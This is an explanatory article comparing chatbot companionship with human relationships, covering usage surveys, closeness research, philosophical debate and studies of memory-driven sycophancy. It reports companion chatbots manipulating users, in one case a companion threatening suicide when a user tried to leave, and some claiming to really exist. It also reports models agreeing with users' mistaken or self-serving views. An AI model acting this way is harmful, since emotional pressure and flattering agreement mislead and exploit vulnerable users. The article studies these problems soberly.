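# How chatbot companionship differs from human relationships: personalisation, constant availability and agreement

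## What close relationships consist of and what a chatbot offers

Chatbot companionship is the use of conversational AI programs for company, comfort or personal advice, which people have mostly sought from one another. For example, a woman who has quarrelled with her sister on the phone and cannot sleep might want to tell someone about it at midnight. She can message a friend or open a chatbot.

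The friend has work in the morning and may be asleep. If she answers, she may be tired, she may like the sister, and she may have heard about this quarrel twice already and think the woman was in the wrong. At some point she will want someone to listen to her, too. The chatbot replies within seconds at any hour and has no needs for the woman to consider. Its replies draw on her account of the quarrel and whatever she has told it before, and they will probably favour her side. Researchers have begun to test whether weeks of such conversations leave people less lonely or more attached to the chatbot, whether they change what people expect of friends and family, and whether they make people more or less ready to apologise after a quarrel.

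### What makes a relationship close

Psychologists who study relationships say that two parties have a relationship if what each one does affects the other, a condition they call interdependence. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) applies to chatbots a definition of close relationships that also requires this influence to be strong, diverse, frequent and long-lasting. Relationships between sisters usually meet this definition.

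Frequency is the easiest of the four for a chatbot to provide. Microsoft judges its chatbot XiaoIce partly by the number of turns in a conversation, and the average rose from five in the first generation to 23 in the sixth, more than in many conversations between people. Duration is harder to judge. In one survey of 92 users of companion chatbots, relationships had lasted about six months on average, which is short for a friendship, but they were still going on, and the products were fairly new. As for diversity, people who talked to ChatGPT daily for four weeks covered 15 kinds of topic, from small talk to emotional support, but people can't share activities such as cooking dinner or bringing up a child with a chatbot.

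Chatbot relationships differ from close human ones in strength of influence, because the user and the chatbot affect each other so unevenly. Some users of the companion app Replika describe changing their habits on its advice. Users can change the wording of its replies, but not the model that generates them. Smith and colleagues regard this lack of mutuality as the greatest difference between the two kinds of relationship, and expect it to outlast technical limits such as poor memory.

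### How closeness builds up

A definition says what closeness looks like once it exists. For how it comes about, relationship researchers use the intimacy process model, which describes a sequence:

1. One person discloses something about herself. The woman writes that she said something cruel to her sister and is ashamed of it.
2. The other person responds.
3. The first person interprets the response. Does it show that the other has understood her, accepts what she feels, and cares?
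4. If it seems to, she feels closer, and she is likelier to disclose again.

Friends also swap roles, so the listener discloses something in turn. The third step, which researchers call perceived responsiveness, matters most for chatbots. It is the sense that a partner understands, values and cares about you. Because it is a perception, it can be strong or weak regardless of what goes on inside the partner. For example, a devoted friend who answers clumsily may score low on it.

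Smith and colleagues review evidence that chatbots can get people through all four steps. When experimenters asked participants to tell a secret to either a person or a chatbot, the secrets were equally intimate. In another study, people read descriptions of good and bad experiences along with replies to them, and rated the AI-generated replies as more compassionate and responsive than those of trained crisis-line workers. But in an experiment where participants spent 20 minutes with a person face to face, a person online, or Replika, they found the human partners more responsive and liked them more, even though the Replika conversations were the most positive in tone. The last two results may not conflict, because the studies used different chatbots and judging a written reply to someone else's experience is a different task from having a conversation of one's own.

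People can feel cared for by a chatbot even when they know it is a program. Smith and colleagues describe two layers of processing. People react automatically to anything that talks like a person, and may then reflect that it is a machine, which tends to weaken the feeling. On one account, lonely people more often skip the reflection. Other users feel cared for while still aware that the companion is a program. One Replika user wrote that they knew "in the back of my head" that it was an app, but were happy with it anyway.

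When something has gone wrong, people want more from friends than a feeling of closeness. Relationship researchers distinguish between comfort, information and advice, and practical help such as money or a lift from the airport. A chatbot can offer comfort, information and advice, though some of the information may be false. It cannot drive the woman to her sister's house or put an arm round her.

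### What kind of program this is

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built the first chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966. It mostly rephrased users' own sentences back to them, yet some users felt understood and asked for time alone with it. Today's chatbots run on a large language model, a program that predicts, fragment by fragment, what is likely to come next in a text. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, then adjust it using people's judgements of its replies, which also accounts for some of its tendency to agree. When the woman types about her sister, the software sends the model her message and the conversation so far, perhaps with instructions and stored notes about her, and the model generates a reply based on them.

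Companies sell such models in two forms. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are made for friendship, romance or emotional support. Users of Replika, which dates from 2017, name their companion, design its appearance and choose whether it is a friend or a partner. Character.AI's users build and talk to invented characters. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are made for any task, from tax questions to computer code. Their makers did not design them as companions, but people also use them that way. The companies call such use rare, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*.

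In practice, people's uses of the two kinds of chatbot overlap. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 people who spent more than three hours a week with either ChatGPT or Replika, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some used Replika for help with writing, and some confided in ChatGPT. Users of both products valued their constant availability and endless tolerance, which humans don't have.

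That overlap is a reason to think of these as structural features, meaning features that follow from how companies build, train and sell chatbots, and so appear across products and conversations. Constant availability is structural because software does not need to sleep. A single odd reply is not structural, and neither is a flirtatious character that a particular user picked. Some human friends also answer at midnight, and some agree with everything, but those traits belong to the particular friend, and the woman can ring someone else. Structural features can still change if a company decides to change them. It could train its model to disagree more or limit the hours of use, though it would perhaps have to accept that some customers would like the product less.

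Researchers often call attachments to chatbots "parasocial", a word for bonds with someone who does not return them, such as a singer, a sports star or a character in a novel. The word fits in that the affection runs one way, but a chatbot, unlike a singer, answers. The woman can tell a chatbot about her quarrel and, a few seconds later, get back a question about what her sister said next. That answer is the second step of the intimacy process, and the later steps depend on it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) apply the word to chatbots in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, while Smith and colleagues say the chatbot's ability to respond sets it apart.

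### How many people do this

Published figures for chatbot companionship range from 4% to nearly 80%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the survey questions, because having once tried a chatbot for company, using one every week, and feeling attached to one are very different things.

Survey estimates differ most when they count any use. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which one in ten said they had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice and only 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five had used them for emotional support. Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, put the share of "AI companion users" at 27%. Use is very unlikely to have nearly tripled in three months.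 The Elon researchers counted anyone who had used a language model for "social, emotional and personal purposes", a much broader definition than Pew's, and their percentage is of internet users rather than all adults. Wording also matters in Britain, where 18% of respondents to an Ipsos (2025) survey had used AI for advice on personal problems and 11% as a companion or someone to talk with.

Figures for young people are also lower when surveys ask about purpose. Common Sense Media, a US organisation that studies children and media, found that more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions, but only a third used them for friendship or romantic conversation (The Express Tribune, 2025, *One-third of teens reportedly use AI for friendship or romantic chat*). Gallup found a similar share in a far larger survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In that survey, 33% had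 used AI as a companion, while 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

Weekly use is much less common, and two British surveys with different figures for any use have similar figures for weekly use. Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support at least once in the previous year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) report that 20% of 2,002 UK adults said they had ever used an AI companion. Of those, 31% had used one only once or twice, and 44% used one at least weekly, which is about 9% of the whole sample. Roughly one British adult in ten may therefore be a regular user, though the 9% figure is probably somewhat high. Enock and Margetts recruited through an online panel, and 93% of their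 respondents had used a chatbot of some kind, compared with 58% in another 2026 survey that they cite.

The British surveys also differ over which products people use. Enock and Margetts gave Replika and Character.AI as examples when reporting their 20%. Kirk and colleagues found that, apparently among the third who had sought company or support at all, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and only 5% a product designed for companionship. Some of Enock and Margetts's respondents may therefore have been thinking of ChatGPT. Still, Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) counts 16 million daily and 68 million monthly users of English-language companion apps worldwide.

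Feeling attached to a chatbot is rarer still. *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, by the polling company Verasight, reports that 6.4% of 1,000 US adults surveyed in November 2025 said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with one. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI for mental health feel little attachment* covers 353 adults who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. Even in this group, only 16% felt very or extremely attached to the AI they used most, and 40% felt no attachment at all. Axios describes a survey by the researcher Walter Pasquarelli in which nearly 80% of British and American 18-to-34-year-olds had some experience of using chatbots for companionship, but fewer than 10% of people in every age group felt a bond.

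A small percentage of adults can still be a lot of people. If a tenth of US adults use chatbots for emotional support, and 16% of those are strongly attached, that is about four million adults. The two percentages come from different surveys with different questions, so this is only a rough estimate.

### How to read the effect sizes

Studies of how chatbots affect people report results in several units, and the same effect can look large in one and small in another.

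Cohen's d compares two groups. It is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose people who talk to a chatbot for a month average 46 on a 100-point loneliness scale, a comparison group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 20. Dividing the difference of −4 by 20 gives a d of −0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the chatbot user would be the less lonely of the two about 56% of the time with a d of −0.2 and about 71% of the time with −0.8, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

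A standardised coefficient, often written β, usually comes from comparing people who use chatbots by different amounts. It is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome differs when use is one standard deviation higher and the other factors in the model stay the same. If the β between hours of use and loneliness is 0.1, someone whose hours are one standard deviation above average is, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation lonelier. If use is the only factor in the model, β equals the correlation, and its square is the share of the variation in loneliness that use accounts for, in this case 1%. β does not show whether use affects loneliness or loneliness affects use. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but its researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness had led these young people to AI or using AI had made them lonelier, as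 Gault notes.

If a share of people rises from 10% to 15%, that is an increase of five percentage points, or 50%, which sounds more dramatic. Some researchers also use "percentage points" for points on a 0-to-100 rating scale. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of a model that were more or less relationship-seeking, meaning that the model acted as if it wanted a bond, through warmth, humour and claimed feelings. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the versions that avoided a bond, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 5.35 to 9.45. The difference in helpfulness was 0.22 points, with an interval from −1.85 to 2.29. This interval includes zero, so the study did not detect an effect on helpfulness. Because the interval is also narrow, it is evidence against a sizeable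 effect, which a wide interval around zero would not be. Comparing the 7.4 points with a Cohen's d also requires the standard deviation of the ratings. If that were 25, d would be about 0.3.

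## A partner with no needs of its own

If the woman's friend answers at midnight, the friend loses some sleep, and the woman may have to listen in turn when she would rather keep talking about her sister. With a chatbot, the woman can do all the talking without having to fit in with anyone's plans, and she can close the app halfway through a reply without being rude.

Many users like that a chatbot has no needs of its own. Young adults interviewed for *The Real Her?* (2025) said they could express themselves more freely when they didn't have to consider the other party's emotional state. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), people with AI partners said their relationships took very little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening others. As Smith and colleagues point out, accepting support from another person can oblige you to return it, and someone who already owes a friend several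 long phone calls may hesitate to ask for another.

The conversation also leaves hardly any mark on the chatbot, whereas her friend might be cool towards the sister for months.

### What chatbots provide and what they lack

Smith and colleagues assess chatbots against the four features of a close relationship and three of its benefits: a feeling of connection, support and personal growth. They also separate the limits that better technology may remove from those it probably won't.

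| What close relationships involve | What chatbots provide | What is missing | Could better technology supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong influence on each other | Some users change their moods and habits | Users change the replies, but not the model | Probably not |
| Many kinds of activity | Conversation on almost any subject | Meals, chores, bringing up children | Partly, through robots |
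| Frequent contact | Several conversations a day, some lasting hours | Some products charge for longer or more complex conversations | Yes, but price is the obstacle |
| Contact over a long time | Months or years of conversation | A shared history, if the chatbot forgets | Yes, and memory has improved |
| A feeling of connection | Replies that seem understanding, and apparent confidences | Being chosen by someone selective | Probably not |
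| Support | Comfort, information and advice at any hour | Touch, practical help, and the chance to support the partner in return | Touch and practical help, perhaps |
| Personal growth | A place to try out interests and identities without judgement | Surprise, since the novelty wears off sooner | Perhaps |

Memory seems to have improved the most. Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of about 3,000 Reddit comments in which Replika users complained that they had to keep reminding their companions of basic facts, including their own names. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had had AI partners as young adults. Some described companions that remembered birthdays and anniversaries, or brought up small details from much earlier conversations. One woman took this as a sign that her companion really cared. The two groups used different products, so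 the comparison is loose, but it fits Smith and colleagues' expectation that memory would improve quickly.

Better memory helps with only part of the problem. A chatbot that remembers last year's quarrel can give the woman better advice about this year's, but their shared history still covers only her life. Smith and colleagues expect that chatbots may soon run in robots that can offer touch and share activities. Such a robot might hug the woman, but it would still have no need for comfort from her.

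The row on personal growth draws on self-expansion theory, which holds that people want to gain new skills and perspectives, and do so partly by taking on some of a partner's. A friend who takes up climbing may get the woman to come along. A chatbot can talk about climbing, but it has no hobby of its own to introduce her to. In one two-week study, new Replika users talked to it for an average of about 20 minutes on the first day and about 10 minutes a day from the third day on. In a three-week study of another chatbot, Mitsuku, participants disclosed less and liked the chatbot less over time. But the people in these studies had little experience of chatbots and may not have wanted a companion, and excitement also fades in relationships between people.

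### What people gain by giving

Someone who only receives in a relationship may miss out, because research on human relationships suggests that people also benefit from giving. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that sacrificing something for a partner can bring positive emotions and improve the relationship. They also cite a study that followed people over time and linked giving support to lower mortality among those who gave it, although this kind of study can't prove that the giving caused the difference.

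Chatbot users have few such opportunities, because a chatbot never has to revise for an exam or move out of a flat. Smith and colleagues conclude that users miss out on the benefits of supporting a partner and of having to negotiate and compromise. They infer this from what happens between people, not from an experiment comparing people who looked after a chatbot with people who looked after a friend.

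Some companion chatbots act as if they have needs, which also complicates the inference. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said good morning to her companion each day and told him she loved him, and he repeatedly asked whether she really did or was only using him. When another participant told his companion he was tired of studying, it said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he found himself asking what was wrong. These users did have to listen and felt obliged to give comfort. Shekhar and Mabaso (2026), in *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, describe a similar finding from an analysis of 582 posts in a Replika forum, where users increasingly attended to the chatbot's apparent needs as if the care went both ways.

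A companion's behaviour can be much worse than needy. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had a companion that another user had modelled on a mentally ill character from a book. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

Comforting a chatbot might bring some of the benefits of comforting a friend if people gain from feeling useful, because a simulated need could be enough for that. It wouldn't be enough if they gain because the partner recovers, repays them or trusts them more. The studies of human couples can't separate these explanations, because a human partner usually provides both the chance to feel useful and a real response. Chen and Hiniker argue that products which ask for care exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship, and that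 the company profits from the time and money users put in.

### Being chosen

A friend can choose to turn her phone off, while a chatbot responds with full attention to anyone who downloads it. Smith and colleagues think the friend's choice matters because part of the thrill of a new relationship comes from not knowing whether the other person will like you back, and people find it especially rewarding when someone selective does.

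Smith and colleagues suggest that unconditional warmth may be less rewarding than warmth from someone who might have withheld it. They support this with the 20-minute experiment, in which students liked the human partners more than Replika, even though Replika's tone was more positive and the students who talked to it worried less about the impression they were making.

The experiment doesn't really test that explanation, because the human partners were strangers taking part in a study and hadn't chosen the students either. The results also date from 2022 or earlier, when companion chatbots often gave scripted or irrelevant replies. Such replies make a chatbot seem unresponsive, even if it is cheerful.

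Experiments that vary only what people believe about their partner are more informative. In one, participants talked about their feelings to a partner they believed was either a person or a chatbot, and their mood and sense of the relationship benefited equally in both cases. In another study, people who knowingly shared good news with a chatbot felt about as connected and happy as people who shared it with a human. Participants also preferred a supportive conversation with ChatGPT to an unsupportive one with a person.

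These results count against the idea that people always discount kindness from a machine. But they come from short conversations between strangers, in which neither partner has chosen the other in any important way. A brief laboratory session can't reproduce the experience of having a friend who has kept answering for ten years, even when she had other things to do.

A chatbot that cannot refuse its user also cannot leave. Shekhar and Mabaso describe research in which this predictability eased users' fear of abandonment but made the bond less authentic, since the machine could not choose to stay. The reassurance is also limited, because a company can alter or withdraw the product. Smith and colleagues report that when Replika's maker temporarily removed erotic role-play in 2023, the share of negative posts on Replika's Reddit forum rose and stayed higher for close to a month.

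### When a chatbot seems to confide

In the intimacy process model, friends take turns disclosing things about themselves. A chatbot has no childhood memories or fears, but it was trained on a vast amount of writing by people who have them, and it can produce similar stories. In the four-week study of daily conversations with ChatGPT, researchers used a language model to classify more than 300,000 messages. The text version of the chatbot "disclosed" about as much as the participants did.

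Experiments suggest that these simulated confidences affect users. In one three-week study, researchers set a chatbot to disclose nothing, a little or a lot about itself. Its disclosures led participants to disclose more and feel closer to it, as the model predicts. In another experiment, people talked to a chatbot about something stressful. Their stress fell more when the chatbot both validated their feelings and disclosed something in return than when it did only one of these.

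One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, an autistic man, complained to his companion that his family didn't understand him. The companion replied that its own family had seemed to hate its autism. The companion had no family, but he felt they could relate to each other because of this story, and said the subscription was worth the money for his mental health. He got the comfort of meeting someone in the same position, but learned nothing about how another autistic person copes with a difficult family.

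Not all users welcome signs of an inner life in a chatbot. Shekhar and Mabaso also describe an analysis of more than 33,000 posts and screenshots from a Replika forum. It linked deep self-disclosure with fear, particularly when the chatbot appeared to think independently.

The strongest evidence that a one-sided bond can rival human ones comes from people who already have such a bond. In a survey of 101 Replika users that Smith and colleagues review, participants reported more satisfaction, support and closeness with Replika than with a colleague, an acquaintance or even a close friend, though not a close family member. The survey sampled very different people from the study of students, which seemed to find the opposite. It left out everyone who had tried Replika and got bored, and people with disappointing friendships may be likelier to keep using it. The students hadn't gone looking for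 an AI companion. Across the field, Smith and colleagues find that studies of existing users tend to be positive, while people whom researchers assign to a chatbot tend to lose interest.

The survey shows that some people value a chatbot above most of the people in their lives. It can't show how common this is, or whether it happens because the chatbot is very good or because their friendships are rather poor.

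### Feeling close to what one knows is a program

Both the autistic man and the woman whose companion threatened suicide had chosen and installed their apps. They knew they were talking to a chatbot but still reacted to it. Smith and colleagues call this "dual consciousness".

Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt lonely on a trip and sent her companion a photograph of the place. He recommended a nearby restaurant and, when she asked how he knew it, said he had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. The restaurant was real, and although she knew the business trip wasn't, she no longer felt lonely in that moment.

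Part of the explanation is that people react automatically to anything humanlike, which makes them polite even to computers. Shih (2026), in *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships*, draws on a school of Buddhist psychology to explain why reflection doesn't stop this reaction. Someone who mistakes a coiled rope for a snake in dim light will see the error in better light. But the illusion would be harder to shake off if the rope could move and hiss, and companion chatbots similarly keep behaving in ways that fit what their users imagine.

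Shih's theory is untested. Her main example is Sony's robot dog AIBO, which needed charging and software updates, so its owners were constantly reminded that it was a machine. After Sony stopped repairing the dogs in 2014, some owners thought a proper farewell was necessary, and there were around 700 Buddhist memorial services for the dogs between 2015 and 2018.

Not all users keep the two thoughts separate. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would, and she concluded that he probably did love her. In a thesis on friendship with robots, Ruby Jean Hornsby argues that the distinction matters ethically. In her view, someone who believes that a robot is their friend is deluded, while someone who only imagines it is playing make-believe. The traveller's enjoyment of the business trip looks like make-believe.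 But a person may move between belief and make-believe, and some companions encourage belief by claiming to really exist.

Users may also feel duties towards a chatbot without holding false beliefs about it. In Manoli and colleagues' interviews, which also appear in *Digital Companionship* (2025), some Replika users felt morally responsible for their companions whether or not they thought the companions had humanlike abilities. Other users wanted to keep the "right to turn Replika off", which nobody has over a human companion.

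### Whether a chatbot can be a friend

Philosophers disagree about whether a bond like this can be a friendship. Symons and Sanwoolu (2025) argue in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?* that it can't. They begin by asking whether anything would be missing if chatbots kept everyone from feeling lonely, public health improved, and people preferred chatbots to human company.

Symons and Sanwoolu think so, and part of their case concerns finitude, the fact that people have limited time and energy and will die. In the film *Her*, the lonely writer Theodore falls in love with an AI called Samantha. He is shaken to learn that she is talking to more than 8,000 other people and claims to love more than 600 of them. A person who spends the evening with you gives up other things she could have done, which economists call an opportunity cost. For Symons and Sanwoolu, such sacrifices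 are part of what makes love valuable, as are growing older together and building up a shared history. Even a con man who fakes love has to give up his evenings, and he might come to mean it, whereas Samantha gives up nothing. In Religion Unplugged's *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is*, Sanwoolu says more bluntly that attention means nothing if the giver sacrifices nothing to provide it.

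Symons and Sanwoolu argue that a company couldn't fix this just by imposing scarcity on each companion, such as by allowing it only a few close relationships, giving it an energy level that runs down, or making it age and eventually die. Close relationships also consist of special obligations. If a girl forgets her lunch, her father may take it to her instead of dividing it among all the hungry children at her school. A father who never favoured his own child would be failing as a father. Yet he shouldn't bribe a university to admit her, so he has to judge when loyalty outweighs fairness.

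They argue that AI cannot make such judgements because developers train it to improve a single numerical score, which forces every kind of value onto one scale. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a single score can guide training without limiting the trained model to one kind of consideration. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet they can weigh promises against pleasures. The argument from finitude doesn't depend on this step, but without it the argument is open to the engineer's objection.

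In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) ask whether a person can be a friend to a chatbot. Friends want each other to do well, for the other's own sake. People and animals can do well or badly in their own right, but Lott and Hasselberger argue that software has no good of its own, since its needs and interests depend on those of someone else. A would-be friend therefore has nothing to care about, however much they get out of the conversation.

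Lott and Hasselberger direct their argument partly against defenders of one-sided bonds. The roboticist Kate Darling compares robots to pets, which people love without expecting equal love in return. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker proposes the term "e-friendship" for affection that runs only from the person to the machine. But a neglected dog suffers, so its owner can act for the dog's sake. Lott and Hasselberger's argument applies to existing AI systems and would fail for any system that turned out to have interests of its own.

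In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that robots could plausibly meet the most demanding ideal of friendship, Aristotle's friendship of virtue, in which each friend values the other for who they are. Critics object that a robot only fakes the signs of friendship. Danaher replies that we can't directly observe our human friends' feelings either. We judge them by what they say and do, and he argues that we should judge a robot the same way if it consistently behaved like a friend.

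This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to know exactly what goes on inside a friend. But a chatbot's behaviour is weaker evidence of affection than a friend's. Developers adjust language models towards replies that people like, so we should expect a chatbot to write affectionate sentences whether or not it feels any affection. A human friend also gives other evidence, such as turning up to help when it is inconvenient. Danaher's argument may suit a future robot that makes sacrifices for people better than it suits an app.

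Symons and Sanwoolu's main argument is about what the chatbot is. They stipulate that talking to it could feel just like talking to a person, but say that users who believe they have a close relationship with it are mistaken. Because the argument isn't about how users feel, no finding about loneliness could refute it, and it doesn't predict that they will feel any worse. Symons and Sanwoolu compare chatbot companionship to a pill that removes loneliness, which many people would take.

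Sanwoolu's blunter claim can also be read as a prediction that people will value attention less once they know their partner gave up nothing to provide it. This prediction can be tested, and the experiments that varied what people believed about their partner have so far given it little support. Smith and colleagues treat the difference between human and artificial empathy as an open empirical question.

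The argument about obligations bears on what a user receives, though mostly later. A friend with a duty to her may lend her money next year or drive her to hospital. Lott and Hasselberger's argument is about what she can give. If she accepts it, she can stop feeling guilty about leaving a companion that claims to miss her, but she also has to look elsewhere for someone to care for.

The two sides are closer on practical questions. Danaher argues that robots that fall short of the ideal could still fill other roles in a person's life. Symons and Sanwoolu accept that badly isolated people with no prospect of human company would probably be better off with an artificial companion than with none.

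## Personalisation and memory

When a woman tells an old friend about a quarrel with her sister, the friend already knows who the sister is and how their last three quarrels ended. A chatbot starts from a model that is the same for every customer, and the software supplies any information about her as text alongside her latest message. Personalisation depends mostly on what that text includes and who chooses it.

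### How a chatbot comes to fit its user

Personalisation usually depends most on the current conversation. If a user has mentioned that she works nights, the chatbot's advice can allow for that. Some recent models can take in more than a million tokens (fragments of text, often about a word long). *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports on 38 US students who put their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks, which came to about 34,000 tokens per student. At that rate, a million tokens would hold roughly a year of conversation.

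Models can also infer things that users never stated. Jain and colleagues had two models infer each student's politics from the two weeks of chats. The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description as reasonably accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

Users can also write standing instructions, which the software adds to every conversation. These may be as short as "be blunt with me", or they may describe a whole persona with a name, a temperament and a past. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had built partners this way on general-purpose assistants, using 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Participants found updates that changed a companion's behaviour more disruptive than anything their friends or the public thought of the relationship. Some people responded by rewriting the companion's instructions,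 and some moved it to another company's chatbot. Users can move a persona because it is text, but the company that runs the chatbot controls the model that generates the replies.

Chatbots can also draw on information from a user's other accounts. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can use a person's search history, and that Meta's assistant draws on Facebook and Instagram data. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers have been able since August to set up tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives. On one of those plans, the woman could have ChatGPT summarise her sister's emails as they come in. ChatGPT would then have access to the sister's own words, which it otherwise has only if the woman pastes them in.

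### One remark, from storage to reuse

Memory carries information from one conversation to the next. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, released in April 2024, mostly saved things when users gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes the notes itself. A much more capable version followed on 4 June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). OpenAI had cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of its earlier level, so it could start offering them the feature too.

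Suppose that in June the woman types, in the middle of a long complaint, that her sister never listens.

1. She doesn't ask ChatGPT to remember this, so the 2024 system would probably have lost it.
2. The background process goes over the chat later and might produce a note such as "User's sister doesn't listen to her."
3. The process updates its notes as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".
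4. In September she opens a new chat and asks whether to invite her sister to a birthday dinner. The software supplies the model with notes that seem to bear on the question.
5. The reply suggests keeping the evening short, since her sister tends not to listen.

By September the woman may have made up with her sister and forgotten the remark. She can look at a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, correct it, or tell ChatGPT not to raise the subject. But she would have to think to check. Jain and colleagues say companies reveal little about how their commercial systems build and use such profiles.

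What worries researchers most is the second step, where something she said in anger became a fact about her sister.

### What the notes leave out

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested what happens when a memory system stores a user's mistake. They used exam questions in science and medicine, and moral dilemmas with a widely accepted answer. One language model played a user with a plausible misconception and another played the assistant, for up to four turns each. The researchers then asked a model the original question, giving it either the whole conversation or only a commercial memory system's notes on it. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions a model had answered correctly with no context but now got wrong by agreeing with the user.

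On the moral dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 switched to the user's side 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation. With notes from a memory system, the rate was 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. On the science questions, the rate never rose above 4%. The woman's question about her sister is much more like the moral dilemmas than the science questions.

Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the problem to how the systems make notes, which tend to keep what the user believes and leave out the reply that corrected it. When the simulated assistant argued against the user instead of supporting her, Mem0's rate fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%, while Zep's fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user then admitted her mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

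A friend's memory is also patchy, but in a different way. She may have forgotten what the sister said and still remember thinking that the woman was being unfair. She has met the sister and has her own opinion of her. If the woman says in September, "You agreed with me at the time," the friend can say that she didn't. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes a test of whether a chatbot instead goes along with a user's memory of something that isn't in its stored memory. Smith and colleagues point out that close relationships deepen because each conversation builds on earlier ones, and these include arguments.

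The users in Bensal and colleagues' experiment were simulated, and developers add these three systems to their own products, so the numbers don't apply directly to ChatGPT. The fault also looks fixable, since sycophancy fell substantially when the researchers had a memory system include the assistant's side of the conversation or store a summary of the exchange. Memory helped when the user had been right, with correct notes turning 72–87% of a model's wrong moral answers into right ones. Stored beliefs strongly affect answers whether the beliefs are right or wrong, so a good system has to judge when to leave them out. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents ignore, limit, update or use a memory as the situation requires.

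### Does a profile make a chatbot more agreeable?

Jain and colleagues tested this with real people's chats. They took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the poster had. Five models answered the posts with no context, with two weeks of a student's chats, or with a short memory profile distilled from those chats. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the poster had done something wrong.

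| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

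In three of the five models, the profile had a far larger effect than the conversations it came from, although it contained less information. Jain and colleagues suspect this was because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, didn't become significantly more agreeable with either kind of context, so the effect isn't inevitable. The study covers only 38 students, and the researchers built the memory profiles themselves because companies don't open their own memory features to outside testing.

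*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that found a smaller effect. It used 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into agreeing with invented users, and counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorsed a claim it should have corrected or qualified. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised the rate by 6.97 percentage points. A past conversation also raised it, whether with the user or with somebody else. A long stretch of impersonal text lowered it slightly.

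Personal material raised agreement in both studies, but their results for impersonal text differ. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, unrelated chats about facts and writing tasks made Llama 4 Scout 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 points more. The studies used different models, tasks and definitions, which may explain the difference.

### The chatbot as a mirror

Jain and colleagues treat sycophancy as a kind of mirroring, in which one party reflects the other's views, values or self-image. The idea can be applied to companionship, since most of the information a chatbot has about the woman's life came from her. If its replies also lean towards her view, she gets her own account of the quarrel back, better phrased and apparently from someone else. The better the chatbot fits her, the more easily she can guess its replies and the less she learns from asking, whereas friends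 are useful partly because their replies are harder to guess.

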